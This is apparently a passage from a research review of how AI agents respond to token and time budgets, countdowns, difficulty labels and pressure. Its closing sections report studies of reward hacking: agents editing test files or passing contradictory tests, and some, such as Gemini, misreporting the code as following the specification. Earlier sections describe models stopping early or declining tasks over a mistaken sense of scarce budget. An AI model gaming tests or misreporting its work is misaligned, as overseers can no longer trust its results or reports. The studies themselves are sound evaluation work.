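The best way to spend a time budget also depends on how fast the tools are. Ma and colleagues added artificial delays to the text games and compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. With no delay and 50 to 120 seconds to play a game called *Detective*, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models because it could take more turns. When each action took about 50 seconds, all the models could take a similar number of turns, and the largest did best because it chose better actions. More time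 clearly raised scores in the games, where the models had to explore, but had little effect on the machine learning projects, where the first few versions of the code often determined the result.

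## Showing agents how much budget is left

Models can't reliably track how much of their budget is left, but a countdown can supply that number. Countdowns helped some of the models in Sehgal and colleagues' negotiations, though an agent that can see its budget shrinking may also stop while it has plenty left.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its context window

In September 2025, the company Cognition began running its coding agent, Devin, on Anthropic's new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune, in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, that Cognition's researchers saw the model cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of space, even when it had plenty left.

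A model's context window is all the text it can draw on at once, including the response it is writing. An agent's window fills as it opens files and runs tests. Sonnet 4.5's standard window held 200,000 tokens. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's software tells the model this total at the start of a conversation and updates the count after each tool call, for example to 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining. Anthropic trained the model to use this count to persist "until the very end rather than guessing how many tokens remain".

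Cognition saw nearly the opposite with Sonnet 4.5, which began summarising its work and making quicker decisions to finish as its context window filled. The model also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though its estimates were very precise. It is unclear why a model that receives a token count would make this mistake. The count is slightly out of date between tool calls, but that would make the model overestimate what it had left.

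Cognition responded by switching on a version of the model with a one-million-token context window but letting it use only 200,000 tokens. This raised the stated budget fivefold without changing the enforced cap, and the shortcuts stopped, so the stated budget is the most likely cause of the behaviour. However, this was a developer's observation, not a controlled experiment. Nolan gives no failure rates with and without the change, and the million-token version may have differed from the standard one in other ways.

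Anthropic's engineers had the same trouble with Sonnet 4.5. Their harness used compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary to free up space. Anthropic reports that the model still wrapped up early, so the engineers had the harness clear the context window and start a fresh agent with notes on the work so far. In prompting advice from October 2025, Anthropic suggested telling the model that the harness would compact its context automatically, so it should not stop early to save tokens. The early stopping was gone when the engineers moved the harness to a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, and *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" by that point.

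### Giving up on puzzles that would have fitted

Developers call this behaviour "context anxiety". The name describes what models write and do, and isn't evidence that they feel anything. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues measured it in *Lost in Context* (2026) using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks, one at a time, from one peg to another. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks take at least 4,095. The researchers chose puzzles whose solutions fitted well within the models' token limits.

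A panel of language models then read each attempt and looked for statements such as "beyond my context window". The researchers counted a failure as driven by anxiety when the model gave up and blamed a lack of resources. These made up 73 percent of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66 percent for R1, but only 11 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic introduced its running count with the Claude 4.5 models, so a model can give up over a supposed lack of space even without a countdown. Sonnet 4.5's low share doesn't contradict Cognition, because answering a puzzle in one go is very different from coding for hours in a window that gradually fills.

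Igbinedion and colleagues also asked each model, after it had answered, how many tokens its solution had required. Models that had expressed anxiety overestimated by about 24 percent, while the others underestimated by 19 percent. The researchers conclude that models give up because they overestimate what a task will take. This is uncertain because the estimates came after the answers, and a model that has just declared a puzzle too long may give a high estimate to match. The panel also looked for phrases like "too complex to solve completely", which may reflect reluctance to write out thousands of moves rather than a belief about how many tokens they would take.

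Fine-tuning a model on correct solutions that contained no such statements reduced its rate of context anxiety by more than half.

### Anthropic's task budgets

In 2026 Anthropic began offering developers task budgets, which give Claude a token countdown from a total the developer chooses. The minimum total is 20,000 tokens. The budget covers everything involved in responding to one user message, including Claude's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final text. Unlike the effort setting, it limits the total amount of work.

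A developer's program normally resends the whole conversation with every request, but the countdown charges for each piece of text only once. Anthropic illustrates this with a security check of a software project on a budget of 100,000 tokens:

| Request | New tokens counted | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 for reasoning and a tool call | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 for the tool's result, 4,000 for more reasoning and another call | 88,200 |
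| 3 | 1,200 for the second result, 6,000 for the final report | 81,000 |

The program sent about 20,800 tokens of input over the three requests, much of it repeated. The countdown fell by 19,000 tokens, the amount of new text Claude read or wrote after the opening message.

The budget is advisory because it is meant to let Claude wrap up its work, for example by summarising its findings, instead of being cut off mid-action. Claude may go over the budget if interrupting an action would do more harm than completing it. Developers who need a firm limit also have to set max_tokens, which caps each request separately.

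A budget that is far too small can keep a model from attempting the full task. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that if Claude gets 20,000 tokens for a coding task that would take hours, it may decline the task, narrow it drastically or stop early with a partial result. This is reasonable if the user can use only 20,000 tokens, but it is a problem if the user picked the number casually or an evaluator takes the refusal as a sign that Claude can't do the task. Anthropic advises developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before looking for other causes. To choose a budget, it recommends running typical tasks without one and starting from the 99th percentile of their token use, a level that only one task in a hundred exceeds.

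The countdown can also be wrong. A developer's program can send Anthropic's server the remaining budget, which is useful when the program has replaced old messages with a summary and the server can no longer count them. If the program sends this figure but still resends the full conversation, the server counts the same tokens twice. Suppose Claude has used 50,000 tokens out of 100,000. The program reports that 50,000 remain, the server subtracts the 50,000 tokens it finds in the conversation, and the countdown reaches zero with half the budget unspent. Claude then finishes too soon, although it responds properly to the number it received. A user would see much the same result as in Cognition's case, where the error was in the model's own estimate.

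### A running count of tool calls

Anthropic describes how the countdown affects Claude but gives no scores comparing Claude with and without it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for a count of tool calls. Its Budget Tracker adds a short note after each tool result saying how many calls the agent has used and how many it has left. Agents had the same enforced limit with and without the tracker.

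| Test | Model | Limit on calls | Score without tracker | Score with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| BrowseComp | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 per tool | 12.2% | 14.0% |
| BrowseComp | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 in total | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| τ²-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 in total | 59.0% | 63.2% |
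| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Gemini 3 Flash | 50 in total | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3 Flash | 70 in total | 63.0% | 70.0% |

The tracker helped most when the limit was tight. On SWE-bench Verified with 50 calls allowed, agents without the tracker averaged 46 calls, so many must have hit the limit, probably partway through a repair. Agents with the tracker made almost the same number of calls but solved 18.6 percentage points more of the 500 tasks. With 70 calls allowed, the gain was 7 points.

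On BrowseComp, by contrast, the agents left much of their budget unused. Gemini 2.5 Pro without the tracker averaged about 14 searches whether the limit was 30 or 100. According to Liu and colleagues, it stopped because it thought it had a sufficient answer or because it was stuck, which looks like satisficing. Showing it how many calls it had left raised its score by two points, a much smaller gain than on the repair tasks.

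The tracker also changed how agents worked. In Liu and colleagues' published examples, an agent with a large budget started with broad searches around one keyword, while an agent with a small budget wrote a few precise queries. When allowed 10 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro opened about 13 web pages for every 100 searches with the tracker and about 8 without it. The extra reading made each question about 30 percent more expensive, so some of the improvement at equal budgets came from using more of the budget.

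The tracker came with advice, so it is hard to tell how much the count itself contributed. For web research, the opening prompt recommended three to five varied queries at a time while at least 70 percent of the budget was left, and a single focused query once less than 30 percent was left. Below 10 percent, the agent was to search only if essential. An agent could improve by following these rules even if it had no strategy of its own for a shrinking budget. The advice may matter a good deal, as the reminder to act with urgency did in Sehgal and colleagues' negotiations.

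Liu and colleagues went further with a system called BATS, which also makes the agent keep a written plan and check each proposed answer against the question. The agent then decides whether to continue, try another approach or accept the answer, based partly on the remaining budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24.6 percent on BrowseComp with BATS, almost twice its score without a tracker. However, it averaged 87 searches per question instead of 14, because BATS starts new attempts until the budget runs out. When the researchers let it stop at the first answer that passed the check, it scored 18.7 percent, so the extra attempts account for about half of the gain.

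### Predicting how much more a task will need

Knowing that 30,000 tokens remain doesn't help an agent much if it can't tell whether the rest of the task needs 10,000 or 100,000. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can predict this. They recorded agents working without a budget limit on box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repair and the management of a simulated warehouse. Then, for every step of each recording, they showed the same model the work up to that point, told it how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or say that it could not complete the task.

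For runs that succeeded, a range scored zero if it missed the true remaining cost. Otherwise the score was

score = 1 − (width of the range / true remaining cost)

with a minimum of zero. If a run still needed 1,000 tokens, a prediction of 900 to 1,100 would score 0.8, and a prediction of 600 to 1,400 only 0.2. A prediction of 400 to 900 would score nothing, and neither would declaring the task impossible.

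On software repair, the true cost fell inside the five models' predicted ranges only 7 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model. Across all the models and tasks, predictions of the remaining cost were more often too low than too high. Igbinedion and colleagues also found that models guessed too low, except for those that gave up, which guessed too high.

Models that were better at a task were not much better at estimating the budget it would need. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 76 percent of the web research tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 71 percent, but Sonnet's estimated ranges were right 37 percent of the time and Opus's 23 percent. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget estimation, though in one place they say this figure refers to the accuracy of the ranges and in another to predictions of success or failure. The figure also comes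 from at most 20 combinations of model and task, so the true correlation could be near zero or fairly strong.

Agents were also slow to warn that they would fail. On runs that failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. The table shows how many failing runs each model ever declared impossible, and how many tokens a developer would have saved by stopping at the first such declaration:

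| Model | Failed runs declared impossible | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

In about half of failed runs, the model never gave a warning, although the researchers asked at every step and offered "impossible" as an answer. Agents in ordinary use aren't asked, so they would presumably warn less often. The warnings the model did give were useful, since stopping at them would have lowered overall success rates by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Most of the savings would have come from software repair and the warehouse. Web research runs were usually too short for a warning to save anything.

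Training improved predictions of whether a run would succeed more than predictions of how much it would use. After a small Qwen model was trained to imitate good predictions, its accuracy at telling whether a puzzle run would succeed rose from 25.5 to about 90 percent. Even after further training with reinforcement learning, its predicted ranges contained what the run actually used only 47 percent of the time. The agents had no budget while they worked, so these results don't show how they would react to a countdown. But the results suggest that an agent watching one may continue with a hopeless task for too long, because it expects to need less than it will.

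### What happens when the count runs out

A countdown can show when a run will end or only when an agent must free space in its context window. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) studied agents facing the second kind of limit. Their harness showed each model how full its context window was and warned it near the limit. The model could then replace part of its history with a summary and retrieve the original later if necessary. In the main test, the agents had to answer 90 questions about American government finances from a large collection of documents.

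With a 32,000-token window, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56 percent when it managed its own history and 21 percent when the harness summarised the history automatically. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget indicator, because the model also gained control over what to summarise and when. But it shows that a current model can respond to a shrinking budget by reorganising its work instead of stopping.

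Claude Opus 5.5 mostly did stop. With a 64,000-token window, it usually answered after the first warning, while the other three models mostly made room and carried on. Opus edited its history in only 4 percent of tasks, and with small windows it scored lower than it did with automatic summaries. The habit that Anthropic's engineers no longer saw in Opus 4.5 can evidently appear in a later Claude model in a different harness.

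Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also reacted too early, by summarising while they still had plenty of room. Devoto and colleagues normally told the models to consider summarising only once the context window was 85 percent full. Without that instruction, Kimi typically began at 29 percent of a 128,000-token window, and DeepSeek at 40 percent of a 256,000-token one. They lost detail to save space they did not need, and with windows of 128,000 tokens or more, both scored about 8 points below their scores with automatic summarising, or roughly seven questions out of 90.

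A countdown is therefore most likely to improve an agent's use of its budget when the limit is real, the count is accurate, and the agent can still change its plan, as in the software repairs with 50 tool calls. It is likely to cause early stopping when the count understates what is left, when the budget looks far too small for the task, or when the agent treats a full context window as the end of the job. Developers can address the context window problem by explaining in the prompt whether the agent will lose unfinished work at zero and needs to save something first, or whether the harness will make room and the agent should keep going.

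## Telling a model how hard a problem is, or that it can be solved

People can also try to influence effort without naming an amount of work, by telling a model that a problem is easy, that nobody has solved it, or that a solution exists. These remarks contain no number, so we can't calculate a response slope. But they could still change when a model stops, because they affect whether more work seems worthwhile and what counts as an acceptable answer. In July 2026, OpenAI used several such remarks in a prompt that led to the proof of a 50-year-old conjecture.

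### The cycle double cover prompt

Several mathematicians independently posed the cycle double cover conjecture in the 1970s. A graph here is a set of dots joined by lines, and a cycle is a loop of lines that ends where it started. A bridge is a line whose removal would cut one part of the graph off from another. The conjecture holds that every finite graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that together use each line exactly twice.

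A triangular pyramid is an easy case because each of its six edges borders two of its four faces, so going once around every face uses every edge twice. The same idea works for any bridgeless graph that can be drawn on paper without lines crossing, but other graphs have no such faces. The conjecture excludes bridges because a loop that crosses one can't return without crossing it again.

OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* credits the proof entirely to its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The company also released the instructions it gave the model, as OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*. Several lines seem designed to stop the model from finishing too soon:

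| Wording in the prompt | What it discourages |
|---|---|
| "Assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists" | Looking for a counterexample or declaring the problem hopeless |
| "do not answer that it is open" | Reporting the problem's status instead of working on it |
| "Partial progress does not count unless it implies exactly the resolution above" | Settling for a special case |
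| "Do not return merely because current approaches fail" | Stopping after a first round of attempts |
| "Spend at least 8 hours on this before even thinking of returning" | Giving up early |

Only the last line is an effort budget in the usual sense. The others raise the standard for a finished answer. Without them, a model that stops once its answer seems good enough might respond to a famous unsolved problem with just a proof of a special case or a clear account of the difficulties.

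Assuming that a proof exists also directs the search. Without that assumption, a model would have reason to spend some of its effort looking for counterexamples. If the conjecture had been false, the prompt would have led the model to search for a proof that did not exist. The prompt also gives conflicting instructions about failure. One line tells the model to report its strongest rigorous result and the remaining gap if no proof survives checking, but a later line forbids returning a partial result.

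Most of the remaining text is about organising the search. The model could run up to 64 agents at once, and OpenAI told it to start them on very different approaches without telling most of them which one looked best. The model had to drop an approach that had stalled on a gap as hard as the original problem, unless an agent found a new idea. Other agents had to check every candidate proof for a list of specific mistakes. The model could search the web for standard theorems, but not for a solution or to find out whether the conjecture was still open.

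### What the successful run can show

The model took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, so it did not follow the eight-hour minimum literally. Nothing in the prompt suggests counting the combined time of the 64 agents, which could have exceeded eight hours. More likely, the model treated eight hours as the minimum before giving up, and returned when it had a proof that had survived the checks, as another line of the prompt allowed. Agents often miss requested durations on ordinary tasks too, but stopping early was sensible here.

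Because the run was short, the eight-hour line also can have made a difference only if the model would otherwise have given up within the first hour. That is possible, but a single run with the line in the prompt isn't enough to show it.

The other lines have the same problem. OpenAI used a new model with dozens of parallel agents, a detailed search plan and repeated checks, and any of these may have been essential. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called most of the prompt "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort". However, the prompt contains more advice on how to search than encouragement to continue.

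The proof gives some reason to think that persistence mattered. It first reduces the problem to graphs in which three lines meet at every dot. It then uses a known theorem to label each line with three bits, not all zero, so that the labels at every dot cancel out. The model replaced each label with a pair of three-bit strings, chosen so that any string at a dot is on exactly two of the dot's lines. The lines with a given string then form cycles, and because every line has two strings, the cycles cover it twice. The hard part is making the choices at neighbouring dots agree, which the proof does with elementary algebra.

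Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, suspects that a person would have tried the most natural labelling, seen it fail and moved on, while the model kept trying small variations. This explanation fits the proof, but it is a guess about how the search went. Bloom also traces the main ideas to a 1983 paper that OpenAI did not cite.

Bloom adds that AI companies try many open problems and report only their successes. The public can't tell how often a prompt like this one works without knowing how many other conjectures OpenAI tried.

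A simple prompt is sometimes enough. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Liam Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, describes giving GPT-5.4 Pro a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős without knowing its history. A single prompt produced a proof using an approach experts had not tried. The raw proof was poorly written, so mathematicians had to work out what it meant.

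### Giving up because a problem is open

According to Scientific American, many mathematicians have found that models try to avoid looking for a new proof by pointing out that people have already failed. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, saw something similar when they tested OpenAI models on 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers. They first gave GPT-5.6 Sol web search and asked it to make a sustained attempt and cite its sources. It typically made 18 web search calls per conjecture, and some responses seemed to focus more on the literature and the conjecture's status than on solving it.

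For later attempts, the researchers removed web search and told the models not to discuss the status of the conjecture in the literature. The first attempt had produced a proposed proof or counterexample for 82 conjectures. The second did so for 26 of the remaining 118, and the third for 17 of the remaining 92. These gains can't be attributed to the new instructions, because each later attempt also used a stronger model that could read earlier work on the problem. Experts did not check the proposed solutions, although another run of the same model accepted 84 percent of them.

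A model can also be right not to claim a solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory* (2026), an expert approved when a model made partial progress on an open problem without claiming to have solved it. Anyone whose prompt rules out this response needs a reliable way to catch false proofs, which may be why OpenAI had agents try to refute each candidate proof.

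Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) compare encouraging and plain prompts more closely in *h1*. Their harness, also called h1, has a model write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro six Erdős problems with either one-line or detailed prompts. In the one-line prompt, they asked the model only to prove the statement using the available tools and submit its work. In the detailed prompt, they told it that whether a problem was "open" or "hard" was irrelevant, and cited George Dantzig, who solved two unsolved statistics problems after mistaking them for homework.

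A single attempt with the detailed prompts succeeded more often than six attempts with the one-line prompts, and every attempt had the same $150 limit. The detailed prompts also said that computation was "effectively unlimited", so the stated budget was far larger than the enforced limit.

The difference is large, but the detailed prompts did more than urge persistence. They also explained the tools, set rules for valid proofs, gave worked examples, and told the model not to waste time searching the computer for stored answers. The researchers added some of this text in response to failures they had seen. For example, the model that summarised progress between rounds sometimes endorsed a decision to give up, so the researchers told it to record the mathematical obstacle without repeating that the problem was impossible.

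Software can also make a model persist instead of asking it to. When a proof fails, the h1 harness starts another round, and it continues until a proof passes or the money runs out. On 100 advanced algebra problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 in the ordinary Claude Code harness, 73 in Claude Code with h1's prompt and tools, and 83 in h1. In Claude Code, the model could still stop without a valid proof. The gain from 73 to 83 can't be attributed to persistence alone, because before each new round h1 also wrote a summary of what had failed.

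The search advice in OpenAI's prompt may not have been essential either. The simple loop in h1 often did as well as systems with a prescribed search procedure. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests systems on conjectures about number sequences, reports that a minimal agent resolved more than three times as many conjectures as an elaborate search system had. These problems differ from the cycle double cover conjecture, so the comparison is only suggestive there.

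Persistence alone is often not enough. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures that Bloom had chosen for their difficulty and interest. The paper does not print the prompts, but it describes a harness in which an agent works until it resolves the conjecture or reaches a limit of $300 or 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. Astra's other 66 attempts all reached the $300 limit. Its success rate was about 3 percent, a figure that a single announced success could not provide.

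Astra proved one of its two conjectures and disproved the other. In Jenne and colleagues' sample, proposed counterexamples outnumbered proposed proofs by 70 to 55. Telling a model to assume a proof exists would therefore often mislead it, even if it made the model work harder.

### Calling the same problem easy or hard

There is little published evidence from clean tests of difficulty labels. Such a test would give a model the same problem several times, changing only the sentence that calls it easy, hard, solved or unsolved, and would compare accuracy and the number of reasoning tokens. The problems would need to be obscure, because a model's training data may already identify a famous conjecture as open.

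Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think How to Think*, tested a user prompt that asked the model to think quickly if it found the question easy. In another condition, they wrote the start of the model's response for it, using "This is a simple question, let's think quickly" for easy questions and "It seems difficult, let's think thoroughly" for hard ones. They also swapped the two openings, so that some easy questions were labelled difficult and some hard ones simple.

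The prepared openings shortened responses much more than the request in the prompt did, especially when the label matched the question. This may be partly because the request left the model to judge difficulty. When the researchers asked models to rate how hard questions were, the models often failed to distinguish grade-school arithmetic from competition problems.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because each opening combined a label with an instruction. "Let's think quickly" could shorten a response even if the opening didn't call the question simple. The effect may also depend on the words appearing in the model's own response, whereas a user's remark would appear in the prompt.

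The researchers then trained models to write such labels themselves. Token use fell by more than 70 percent on easy tasks and 40 percent on hard ones, with accuracy roughly unchanged. But the training examples paired the "simple" label with short solutions and the "difficult" label with long ones, so the models had learned what to do after each label, much as models learn to follow an effort setting.

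### Responding to actual difficulty

Models often reason for longer on harder problems, even when nobody tells them the problems are hard. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, had 1,854 people and six reasoning models compare pairs of invented social media posts and choose the one more likely to break a policy on hate speech, without labels showing which pairs were hard. The choice was harder when both posts contained the same slur, because this removed the most obvious difference between them. People took 31 percent longer on these pairs, and the models' reasoning was 51 to 306 percent longer, depending on the model.

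The pattern is weaker on problems near or beyond a model's ability. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) compared two models and found that their responses were sometimes shorter on questions that were hard for both than on questions that were hard for only one.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) found a clearer drop in effort. They used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. One was the Tower of Hanoi, the disk puzzle that Igbinedion and colleagues also used. The others involved swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks. They collected 25 responses per model at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per response.

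As the puzzles grew, all the reasoning models at first used more reasoning tokens while their accuracy fell. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed to almost zero, they began using fewer tokens, even though most responses were far below the token limit. Token use dropped most for OpenAI's o3-mini and least for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Giving the models a correct procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have a basic limit on how well they can use additional reasoning.

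Critics objected that some of the larger puzzles were impossible to answer in full within the token limit. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 13 disks needs at least 8,191 moves. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, the answer alone needs roughly 82,000 tokens, more than the limit. If a model's reasoning showed that the answer would not fit, stopping early would be reasonable.

But lack of space can't explain where the collapse began. Claude was already failing at eight disks, which need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens on the same assumption. A mistaken belief about space might explain some of these failures, since the same model often gave a lack of resources as the reason in Igbinedion and colleagues' tests, even though the solutions fit.

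Critics also pointed out that some of the river puzzles had no solution. Each traveller has a bodyguard and can't be with another traveller's bodyguard unless their own is there too. For more than three pairs, the researchers used a boat that holds three people, which can't get six or more pairs across under these rules. A model that stopped early on those puzzles, or said they were impossible, was right but was still marked as failing. This objection doesn't explain Claude's failure with three pairs either, since that puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

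The critics are therefore right that falling token counts on the largest puzzles are poor evidence of a reasoning limit, but the models also failed on smaller puzzles. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are weak evidence of where current models would fail.

Wang seems to report the opposite pattern, finding that people give up on hard problems while models carry on. The study used published data from six open-weight reasoning models on three kinds of task. On visual puzzles, the models' failed attempts were on average about twice as long as their successful ones. Some of that gap arises because harder puzzles lead to both longer reasoning and more failures. But when Wang compared attempts at the same intuitive reasoning question, failed attempts were still about 39 percent longer.

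On the third task, which tested reasoning about relations, the direction depended on how Wang fitted the data, and each model made only five to eight errors. The data also contain only one attempt per model at each problem, so comparisons on the same problem are between different models and can't show that a given model writes more when it is failing.

Both findings can hold because the studies made different comparisons. Shojaee and colleagues increased the size of a puzzle until no model could solve it, while Wang compared successes with failures on problems that at least some models solved. A model may reason at length on a problem near the edge of its ability and much less on one far beyond it. Even in Shojaee and colleagues' experiment, Claude often settled on a wrong answer early in a failed attempt and then used up its remaining tokens without correcting it.

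An evaluator therefore can't judge from the length of a failed attempt whether more effort would have helped. If the attempt was short, the evaluator should first check that the problem has a solution and that the answer fits within the limit. If it was long, the evaluator needs to find out whether the model was still trying new approaches or repeating an early mistake.

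## Whether deadlines and pressure make models cut corners

A model short of time or tokens can go over its budget, hand in unfinished work or cut corners. Cutting corners often takes the least effort. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, agents' attempts to exploit the grading used 5 to 45 percent as many tokens as honest work on the same task, but none of these attempts earned credit.

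A tight budget could therefore make cheating more attractive. Two observations hint at this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts when it believed it was near its token limit, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko recorded agents sleeping until their time was up. However, researchers who measure cheating have mostly varied other kinds of pressure, such as criticism or threats, and the few experiments with deadlines also changed other things.

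### What models say they would do

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, compared what models say about shortcuts with what they do when one is available. They first gave seven models workplace dilemmas, each with an honest option and a shortcut. The shortcuts included marking a failing test as skipped so that the results looked clean, and using another team's reserved computing capacity without asking.

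Each dilemma came with one of five levels of pressure: none, time pressure, an impossible task, repeated failure with criticism, or a threat of shutdown. The models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 cases when they answered as themselves, and in 64 of 700 when the researchers asked them to assume human-like impulses such as stress and frustration.

When human impulses were assumed, each step up the pressure scale raised the odds of choosing the shortcut by 40 percent. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a model that chose the shortcut 10 percent of the time would choose it about 13 percent of the time after one step and 30 percent after four. Nearly all of these choices came from two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the shortcut 25 percent of the time with no pressure and 65 percent under a threat of shutdown.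 Four of the other models never chose it.

This is weak evidence about deadlines. The 40 percent figure comes from a single trend across all five levels, so it doesn't measure the effect of time pressure alone. Asking a model to imagine stress may also lead it to play a stressed person, who might well take a shortcut.

In another of Ozer and Nti's experiments, models made 27 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. Adding a sentence about being under pressure raised their measured impatience 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation, but 12.6-fold when the model had already answered the questions once. Ozer and Nti think models treat a repeated question as a request for a different answer. If so, the effect of pressure is easy to misread in any experiment that applies it through follow-up messages.

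### Coding tasks with a contradictory test

In the second part of the study, models worked as agents on 20 small Python tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, one specification required a function that recognises palindromes, ignoring case and punctuation. "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama" should therefore count as a palindrome, but one test passed only if the function rejected it.

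Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. One test contradicted the specification, so an agent that followed the specification would always fail it. The researchers counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the test file or wrote code that passed the contradictory test.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating runs whose report clearly explained the conflict |
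|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 (86%) | 19 of 103 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 (69%) | 30 of 83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 (65%) | 23 of 78 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 120 of 120 (100%) | 0 of 120 |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 83 of 120 (69%) | 70 of 83 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas each, but these stated choices did not reliably predict how they behaved as agents.

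None of the coding tasks had a deadline. The two kinds of pressure were repeated failure and a threat of shutdown. Ozer and Nti's preregistered test combined them and did not support the prediction that pressure increases cheating. The odds of cheating were 1.76 times as high under pressure, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.01 to 3.07. Because testing several hypotheses makes a false positive more likely, Ozer and Nti corrected for the four they had registered, which raised the p-value from 0.046 to 0.093, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

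Repeated failure may have a real effect that the combined figure doesn't show. Among the three original models that cheated, the cheating rate was 68 percent without pressure, 86 percent after repeated failure and 67 percent under the shutdown threat. Ozer and Nti separated the two kinds of pressure only after seeing the results, so the effect needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

A small change to the instructions had a much larger effect. The researchers added "If a test contradicts the specification, the specification takes priority" and told agents to leave such a test failing and explain the conflict, which they said was acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in 280 runs, half of which included repeated failure. In the matching runs with the original instructions, the five models that cheated did so 88 percent of the time.

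Much of the cheating therefore came from how models resolved an ambiguous instruction. The original prompt made passing every test the condition for acceptance, so "cheating" is a little harsh when the agent openly reports what it did, as Kimi usually did. The ambiguity is a poor excuse for agents that hid the conflict. Agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97 percent of cheating runs, but explained it clearly in only 30 percent of reports. In 53 percent of its runs, Gemini presented its code in its report as following the specification.

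### ImpossibleBench and its follow-ups

Ozer and Nti based their tasks on the design of *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which alters the tests in two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench for short programming problems and SWE-bench for software repair. In a "one-off" task, one expected value is wrong. In a "conflicting" task, two tests require different results for the same input. No honest solution can pass, so the pass rate measures how often a model cheats.

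GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, the researchers measured how several changes to the set-up affected cheating:

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt: stop and explain any flawed test | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Same stricter prompt | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
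| Option to flag the task for a human and exit | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Same exit option | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions with feedback, instead of one | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

Zhong and colleagues did not test a deadline. The closest condition to pressure is in the last row, where a model learns that its submission failed and has to try again. The five-point rise is small compared with the effects of the prompt and the exit option. Some of it may come from having more attempts, since a model whose first trick fails can try another.

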